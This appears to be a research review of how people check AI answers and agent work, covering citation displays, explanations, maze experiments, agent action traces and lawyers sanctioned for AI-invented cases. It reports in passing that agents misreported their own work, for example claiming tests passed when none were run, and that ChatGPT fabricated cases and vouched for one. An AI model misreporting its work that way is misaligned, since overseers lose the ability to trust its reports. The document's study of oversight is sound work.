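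In the second experiment, reported in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 participants had to cite at least four sources. On average, those with the closed list opened sources 4.5 times and read them for 69 seconds in total, compared with 1.2 times and 23 seconds for those with pop-up cards. About 90% of the closed-list group's visits came from clicks on the numbered citations in the text, not from the list above it, so the difference is weak evidence for putting sources first. A likelier reason for it is that the other layouts let people see a source's title and a snippet without opening it, and many were content with that. Neither experiment included answers known to be wrong, so it is unclear whether the extra reading would have caught any errors.

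Another approach is to show the evidence on the same page as the AI's answer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, all under 30, who preferred excerpts from a source to a bare link because they could see which part the AI had used. This was a stated preference, but a related experiment measured behavior. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. They could open two short documents per claim without leaving the page. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

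The researchers left out the names of the sources to reduce the effect of participants' familiarity with them or bias for or against them. They also suggest that the links in Kim's experiment may have helped more because they looked credible than because of what the pages contained. That could explain the higher agreement with right answers in Kim's data, but credible names should have made the wrong answers more convincing too.

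As in Kim's experiment, the AI was wrong half the time. Participants used its verdict in 35.7% of cases when it was wrong and 73.4% when it was right, which gives a *d′* of about 1.0, much higher than in Kim's experiment. The tasks differed too much to attribute all of this difference to the layout. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing "more research", so they could reject a doubtful verdict without committing to the opposite one. The researchers had also picked the documents and told people to consider them reasonably reliable. Most importantly, no group got ordinary links. The experiment did assign written explanations at random, and they clearly reduced checking. Of the participants who got only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups that also got an explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly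 in how often they used a wrong verdict.

The writing assistant in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes from a library of 162 documents on climate storytelling, and a program automatically compares each quotation with the source. The program underlines the quotation in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking the underlined words opens the document at the passage. Xu and colleagues call the underlines glanceable verification indicators because a writer can take them in without stopping work.

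Twenty-six creative professionals each spent 20 minutes editing scripts with the underlines and 20 minutes with ordinary citation numbers. Hovers over citations rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person with the underlines, but 95% of those hovers were over the underlined quotations, which were plain text in the other version, so the rise doesn't show that people checked six times as much. Hovers over the citation numbers fell to about one per person. People opened source documents 2.58 times on average with the underlines and 1.77 times without, a difference that could easily be chance, and only visits of under 30 seconds rose significantly. Trust in the system rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7.

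The colors did draw attention to the right places. On average, participants hovered over each yellow or red quotation more than three times and each green one less than once. The researchers looked up the 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that were made up. They did not report a similar check of the 1,256 green ones, and they did not measure whether faulty quotations ended up in the scripts. A green underline means only that the words appear in the source. If the accounts agent quoted the contractor's fee of €14,800 correctly, the underline would be green, and the employee would still have to notice that the invoice was for €18,400.

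## Maze experiments on when explanations help people catch errors

For years before chatbots cited sources, researchers hoped that AI systems could help people catch errors by explaining their recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlights on the most influential words of a review or a sentence or two of reasoning for a logic question.

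The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because with a much better AI, people can improve their scores just by accepting every answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

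Book reviews were an exception, where explanations helped people somewhat when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot those mistakes without help. Low motivation doesn't easily explain the poor results elsewhere, since participants earned a bonus for every correct answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that explanations such as highlighted words in a beer review took too much work to check. Someone who reads the highlighted words and then checks that they represent the whole review has more or less done the task. If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when checking it is much easier than doing the task alone.

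### The maze task

To test this, the researchers used mazes because they could adjust the difficulty. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot study.

Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, or a written list of its moves ("left, up, right" and so on). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route closely could find the error. Following the highlighted route was quick even in a large maze, while following the written list took about as much work as solving the maze.

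Five studies with 731 people in total varied the difficulty of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward for a correct answer. The table shows the odds of accepting a wrong exit under the first condition divided by the odds under the second. These ratios are converted here from the paper's model estimates, assuming those are log-odds. For scale, a fall in overreliance from 59% to 20% would give an odds ratio of about 5.7.

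| Comparison | People | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy maze: exit only vs highlighted route | 170 | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Medium maze: exit only vs highlighted route | 170 | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Hard maze: exit only vs highlighted route | 170 | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| Hard maze: written list vs highlighted route | 170 | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
| Hard maze with bonuses: exit only vs highlighted route | 114 | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |
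| Hard maze: 1-cent vs 50-cent bonus | 114 | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |

On hard mazes, the highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance, and the result held up in a second group of participants. The written list contained the same information but reduced overreliance no more than showing the exit alone. A larger bonus also reduced overreliance, but making the check easier had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by fifty.

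In a small extra study, the highlight changed color where the route went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Each saw only about three wrong exits, so the true rate of accepting them could be somewhat above zero. Still, the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when its mistake is obvious.

The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker than it appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the highlighted route made no difference on easy mazes, but the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include the effect found on hard ones. People also accepted few wrong exits on easy mazes to begin with, so there was little overreliance to reduce. The comparison with the written list is also limited because the researchers recruited that group later instead of randomly assigning people to the two kinds of explanation.

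An appendix describes two earlier studies that are closer to source links. Participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and some of them saw the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. The highlights had no large effect, and the researchers stopped the studies early and switched to mazes. Because many participants had skimmed the text, the researchers reasoned that highlights saved little effort when even five paragraphs could be searched quickly. They came up with this explanation, which fits their theory, after seeing the result. They did not test whether highlights would help in a much longer document.

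### When a check is worth its cost

The idea of weighing effort against benefit can be written as a simple rule. Suppose that an answer has a chance *p* of being wrong, that a check has a chance *d* of finding the error, and that an error costs *L* if it gets through. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With a check that costs *C*, the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check is worth making when the second figure is smaller, which means when

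*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a figure from a company's annual filing. The agent is wrong 2% of the time, a check finds half of its errors, and an error costs $500. A check therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5. If the analyst's time costs $60 an hour, she should spend up to five minutes on it.

If the agent's link opens a 90-page filing at page 1, she may need 15 minutes to find the figure and read the text around it. That time costs $15, three times what the check is worth. With a link to the exact line, the check might take her 30 seconds, or 50 cents. The link to the whole filing would be worth following only if the agent were wrong more than 6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the link to the line. A long record of an agent's actions presents the same problem as the whole filing.

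The exact line can also seem to confirm a wrong number, for example if a note on page 71 corrects the figure. Suppose the quick check finds only 10% of errors for this reason. It is then worth $1, so the analyst should still make it, but it will miss the other 90%.

The rule assumes that whoever checks also bears the loss. If an error costs the firm $500 but leaves the analyst with only an awkward conversation that she would pay $20 to avoid, the check is worth 20 cents to her. That covers 12 seconds of her time, which isn't enough even for the exact line, so she would have reason to skip a check that the firm would want her to make. The bonus study modestly supports this reasoning, since people accepted fewer wrong exits when an error cost them more. But the stakes were at most 50 cents a maze, and nobody was reviewing work for an employer.

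*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, which is too many for anyone to check them all. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people who use language models, 51% said they check some answers and not others, and a quarter said they decide based on the likely consequences of an error. One participant reported checking more when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seems less logical, and when it is harder to judge from memory. Another 38% said they always check, which is hard to believe because browsing records show that people rarely open links.

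The rule above is a better guide to when people should check than to when they will, because people act on the error rate they believe in and may not do the calculation at all. The students in Skitka's flight simulator thought that their aid was wrong about a fifth of the time, and they could check it at a glance. The rule implies that they should have checked often, yet they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. They were also busy flying, however, so even a glance took more effort.

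### Evidence that can settle the question

People can't always check a short explanation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, which settles the question. In another, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Similarly, a link to the fee in a contract lets a person check the amount on an invoice, while an agent's statement that it has compared the invoice with the contract sounds relevant but doesn't show whether the amount is right.

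Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 results from earlier experiments. They checked whether people working with the AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This happened in all five results where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well without the explanation.

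The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes were known. At least one of the five is also open to dispute, because Bansal's paper, which Fok and Weld co-authored, had listed the same study of trivia players among those in which people and AI together did not beat the AI alone.

Checking an explanation can also confirm an answer without being able to rule it out. If the AI's route passes through a wall, its explanation is wrong, but another route might lead to the same exit. Likewise, a claim may be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, so a reader who opens the link may still have to search for other evidence.

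Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of overreliance as accepting a wrong answer, because it judges a decision by its outcome. They prefer to ask whether the person could expect the AI to do better than they would. By that standard, an analyst who skips a check that costs $15 but is worth only $5 has made a sound decision, even if the figure turns out to be wrong. A catch rate still shows how many errors get through, but a low one doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the checks may cost more than they are worth.

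### Tests with language models

Most of this research used simulated AI or older, simpler models. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the choice between a whole document and the exact line. Its 162 participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, and 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model but not the article.

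| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers refused | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The shares of wrong answers accepted and right answers refused are approximate because they are calculated from group averages. The three paragraphs saved 13 seconds per answer with no clear loss of accuracy. Extracts from a 90-page filing could save far more time. But people did somewhat better with the full article on answers that summarized or combined several facts. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if short extracts leave out something important.

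With the AI explanation, people accepted 60% of wrong answers but refused hardly any right ones. Their *d′* was about 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the full article and 1.9 for the paragraphs. The explanation therefore seems to have made people much more willing to accept an answer but only slightly worse at telling right from wrong. That may be tolerable when errors do little harm, but not when a missed error does far more harm than a needless refusal.

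The instructions probably added to this effect. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, when they had actually prompted the model to justify the answer. Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which people had opened too little of the evidence or none at all. Their results show how well people judge after opening each kind of evidence, but not which kind they would bother to open.

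Chatbots' explanations can also fail to help people who already have the skill to judge an answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students whether AI answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

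For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as judges instead of people. The most accurate AI systems tended to give reasoning less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. In one small model, errors seemed to become more convincing after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. On school arithmetic problems, the judges accepted some of the model's wrong answers before seeing its reasoning. When they then saw the reasoning, they caught 72% of these errors if the model had not yet had preference training and 60% if it had.

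Adding outside information helped the judges, for example a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or a check of a factual answer against an external source. Rewriting the reasoning in a different style or adding statements of confidence did not help. These results support Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to provide evidence, not just sound reasonable. The language models' judgments matched the student judges' only moderately, so the results may not fully apply to people.

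If they do carry over, better models reduce the value of a check because errors become rarer and harder to find. In the filing example, if the agent were wrong 0.5% of the time and a check had a 25% chance of finding the error, the check would be worth about 63 cents instead of $5. The analyst could then justify following the link to the exact line, but almost no slower check. The value of a check rises again if people give better agents work in which errors cost more.

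### Making people think first

Another way to change the balance is cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they see or accept its advice. The method comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photo of a meal and replace it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people had to choose for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

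When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% who found it on the same meals without AI.

Overall accuracy barely changed (56% and 57%), even though people caught more errors. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, those averages imply that accuracy fell by about five points when it was right. Cognitive forcing seems to have made people better at noticing the AI's mistakes, but also less willing to follow it in general. It would help more where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion.

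Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the differences in their data are small. Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with cognitive forcing and 3.91 without it, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with it and 3.78 without it. Neither difference was significant. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. Participants who trusted and liked the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong.

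The researchers also used a short questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When suggestions were wrong, cognitive forcing significantly improved performance on the whole task, including choosing the replacement, only among people who scored high. But performance at choosing which ingredient to remove improved by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The experiment therefore only partly supports the reasonable concern that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think.

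A newer experiment applied cognitive forcing to the step-by-step plans that agents often show people before starting work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second had to work out how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

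The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking both kinds of question did not help further and may have done harm, so more friction does not always improve checking. But participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful. A company that chose between these designs by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

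## Reviewing the finished work of a web-browsing agent

Many people would rather leave an agent running and review the result later than answer questions about its plan before the work is done. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) list this kind of review among four forms of oversight they found in interviews with 17 software developers. By the time the person returns, the agent may have searched several sites, set filters and made choices that its answer doesn't mention.

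The agent's closing message can be a poor guide to what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and on average the report mentioned about one action in eleven. In some reports, agents also claimed results that the log did not support, such as "All tests pass" when they had run no tests.

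Many web-browsing agents show an action trace, a record of the agent's plan, searches, clicks and stated reasons, often with screenshots of the pages it saw. A trace leaves out less than a source link but takes longer to read. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents. The agents took about 12 steps per run on average, and only three of those steps contained evidence a person would need to verify the answer. A source link skips the other steps but can lose the context. For example, if the agent filtered apartments for students and sorted them by price, the link may open the page without either setting.

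A person can check a single cited sentence by comparing it with one page. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI report that said the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The cited government page gave the date as 3 November, so anyone who opened the link and read the timetable could have caught the mistake. But an agent's answer can be wrong even when every page it cites is accurate, because the error may lie in an assumption, in a part of a page the agent didn't scroll to, or in a source it never visited. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) therefore has reviewers of failed runs look for the earliest harmful "action, omission, or unsupported belief".

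### The price of an aquarium ticket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people notice such errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that several of the researchers had helped build. It shows a full action trace and asks for approval before irreversible actions. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

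In the first study, 12 people each ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

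The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent did not provide them. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

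The other tasks went better, even though the trace was unreliable. When one participant ordered pizza with two side dishes, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In a search for tuna appetizers, five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to a section of recipes whose heading was already visible.

The study can't show whether the trace helped, because every group had one. Some answers were also wrong because the agent couldn't fix a problem that the person had spotted. But agents still fill gaps with estimates. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a newer agent that needed energy data to calculate the carbon footprint of argan oil. It stopped looking after one failed search and used figures for rapeseed and coconut. It warned the reader by listing the substitution among its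 limitations, but the number for argan oil was still missing.

### Three ways to summarize a trace

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that opened screenshots of the evidence. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. The full trace remained available beside each one of the three displays.

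Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge finished answers. They could say that an answer was correct or incorrect, or that they had too little information to tell. The counts in the table were calculated from the reported percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
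| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The specification display looks best, but the researchers did not balance the tasks across the displays. Each display had its own three questions, and only two of the three had wrong answers. For example, everyone who used the flowchart judged which dog genome files were the most recent in May 2020, while everyone who used the specification display judged a list of gyms near a museum in West Virginia. If the genome question was harder, the flowchart would have scored worse even if the two displays were equally good.

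The scoring also differed between displays. "Too little information" counted as a correct judgment for both wrong answers in the citation display, but for only one of the two in each of the other displays. With so few judgments, even the gap between 39% and 65% could be due to chance.

People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative than the ranking. Six participants said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Four mentioned that there was evidence, including one who wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". They seem to have treated the amount of evidence as a sign of its quality. But a display can show a relevant page for every criterion it lists even if the agent misread a page or left out a criterion.

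The displays also repeated the agent's mistakes because the researchers, who prepared them by hand, followed the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the specification display showed a check mark beside it.

### Higher confidence with the same catch rate

For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Participants could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the matching text and screenshot, and other links opened the websites. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with the new display and four with a close copy of the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts of wrong and right answers rejected are this report's calculations from the reported averages.

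| | Original display | Redesigned display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers refused | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers refused | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Time to refuse a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

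The whole rise in accuracy, from 72.9% to 77.1%, came from two right answers that people refused with the original display but accepted with the other. People caught 54% of the errors with each display.

People's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 with the original display to 4.82 with the redesigned one, on a scale where 3 means "somewhat confident" and 5 means "quite confident". With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a company could have used low confidence as a reason to check an answer again. With the redesigned display, this difference disappeared.

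With only twelve participants, however, the study's estimates are imprecise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For accuracy, *g* was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the redesign might have made judgments moderately less accurate or much more accurate. For the change in the catch rate, a rough calculation from the counts gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 28 percentage points.

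The effect on people's confidence in the errors they accepted was *g* = 0.85 (interval 0.01 to 1.88), so the true effect could be very large or practically nothing. Of the nine reported effects, this was the only one whose interval excluded zero, and that interval is too narrow because the calculation treats several ratings by one person as independent. The time saved in finding errors could also be due to chance (*g* = −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12).

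The researchers suggest that highly visible green check marks may have raised confidence, but they did not test this. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the displays that would matter to someone with less time.

### Errors that links cannot show

One question in the last study asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined the board. The agent correctly named Susan Wagner but missed Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar. A link to Wagner's biography would confirm that she belongs on the list but would not show that two names are missing. For another question, the agent reported that no film met the criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. No page could have proved that such a film didn't exist, so the agent had no useful source to link to.

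These are errors of omission by the agent. Links are better at exposing false statements, though they can still mislead. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports by 14 language models and found that links could work and lead to relevant pages while the facts attached to them were unreliable. A person can find a false statement by reading the cited page, but to find a missing board member, they have to look beyond the pages the agent linked to.

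People who follow the links an agent chooses retrace the agent's search. One participant said of agents' citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through". Another participant, in the last study, could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent had searched thoroughly.

In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues recorded where people looked. Fourteen people reviewed eight finished web tasks, half of which had wrong answers, and corrected any mistakes they found. They had source links and the full trace for every task. For half of the tasks, they also had HANSEL, a tool that picks out the pages behind the answer, restores the agent's filters and highlights the evidence.

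When people had only the links and trace, they began 10 of the 42 tasks they got right by going straight to their own browser. With HANSEL, they began none of the 46 they got right that way. They finished half of those 46 without leaving the tool, compared with two of the 42. HANSEL saved time and did no harm on these tasks, since people reached the right answer. But people who stay in the tool would be unlikely to find a source that the agent had missed.

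The results also resemble those of Grunde-McLaughlin's last study. When the agent was wrong, people submitted a correct answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it, a much clearer increase than in the earlier study. That average combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much of the added confidence was false. But some participants accepted the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct.

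### Displays that make a gap visible

A display can reveal some omissions if people have a separate description of what the agent was supposed to do. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people workplace scenarios and finished agent runs to judge. In some sessions, people had only the chat, which showed the prompt, the agent's progress and its output. In others, they also had a graph of the agent's steps. People judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with only the chat and 15 of 23 with the graph as well, a significant difference.

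The graph helped more when the error was easy to see in it. One scenario called for three spreadsheets, but the prompt had left one out, and the graph had a gap where the third branch should have been. In another, the graph showed two groups of articles going to the wrong places. For these two errors combined, people judged 10 of 11 runs correctly with the graph and 5 of 12 without it. For two less visible errors, such as treating a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as a European location, they judged 5 of 12 correctly with the graph and 2 of 11 without it.

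This may explain why a graph helped here when the flowchart did poorly in Grunde-McLaughlin's comparison. A diagram of steps can show that a step is missing, but not that the agent carried one out badly. People who compared different kinds of evidence, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Wu and colleagues did not assign people to these strategies, so the more careful participants may have chosen the better one. Every run also contained an error, so the study can't show whether the graph caused false alarms.

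A list of assumptions can also direct people beyond the path the agent took, because it shows them that the agent could have chosen differently. Someone who reads "assumes the family does not live in Washington" knows what to check. Grunde-McLaughlin's team wrote its lists by hand, but a commercial product would have to generate them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models could find important choices that coding agents had made without telling the user. Organizing the evidence into a graph improved the results of eight models in most settings. But their benchmark scores the models' warnings and doesn't measure whether people act on them.

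### Confidence in a larger study

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of how confidence relates to errors, although with a coding agent. The 36 participants had the agent write short Python programs, some with planted defects that automated tests did not detect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

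Participants were almost as confident about these programs as about the ones they had fixed. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on a program when they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes when they caught it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. The study shows that people can be confidently wrong about an agent's work. Because it did not compare different displays, it does not show that the evidence participants saw caused their misplaced confidence.

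A better interface may improve accuracy without raising confidence. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 people answered questions about an agent's work while the agent was still running. With an ordinary chat display, their average confidence was 70.8% and their accuracy was 45.0%. With a new interface, their confidence was almost the same, at 70.4%, but their accuracy was 57.1%. The paper presents this narrower gap between confidence and accuracy as a description of its sample, and people were overconfident with both interfaces.

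Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how often people caught a hidden defect after the automated tests had exposed one. People caught 12 of 24 when the hidden defect was in the very next program, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. A visible failure may make people more careful for no longer than one task, though the second figure comes from only six people.

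## Lawyers who filed invented citations

Lawyers who file an AI's wrong answer in court can lose money, clients and their license, whereas participants in most of the experiments described so far lost little or nothing by accepting one. Lawyers also have a professional duty to check. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Anyone can check that a cited case exists by typing the citation into a free website, which usually takes a minute or two. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and the judge may look too. If accountability gets people to check AI output, it should get lawyers to check their citations.

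### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known failure is also one of the earliest. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order of June 22, 2023, describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

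Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience, wrote the reply. His firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline. ChatGPT produced an argument but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

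Schwartz confirmed in his firm's database that two of the cases ChatGPT gave him existed. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and couldn't find it, but he vouched for it to the court. He testified that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. It is unclear whether he made this search before the first filing or before a later one.

Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Signing it was much like clicking an approval prompt without opening the evidence. Schwartz checked more than LoDuca did, but he explained away what he found, like the finance employee who sees the wrong fee in the contract and assumes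 there must be an amendment.

They filed on March 1. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded Avianca's brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April, Castel ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce nine of the decisions, and they submitted copies or excerpts of eight. In the *Varghese* excerpt, a lawsuit over a man's death turns into a complaint by a passenger who lost his seat to overbooking. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that he could find the case in the main legal databases. He gave the court conflicting accounts of why he had asked. The plaintiff's lawyers first admitted the problem on May 25.

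Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca raised the issue. Invented cases are also easy to pass on by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage listed three of them in their own brief, though they caught the mistake themselves.

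In early 2023, ChatGPT could not search the web. Lawyers since then have had better tools and a clear warning from the case, which made headlines around the world.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since April 2025. It had 2,334 entries on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The list includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions. Some entries record only a warning.

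Most of the people on the list are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, reviewed the 1,492 US entries in October and found that 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) reports that 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents involved self-represented people and 18 involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

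The total doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check, either. The number of decisions involving lawyers is roughly

*N* = *F* × *h* × (1 − *c*) × *d*,

where *F* is the number of filings that lawyers drafted with AI, *h* is the share of drafts with an invented citation, *c* is the share of those that the lawyers caught before filing, and *d* is the share of the rest that led to a decision in the database. The database gives *N*, but *c* is the catch rate.

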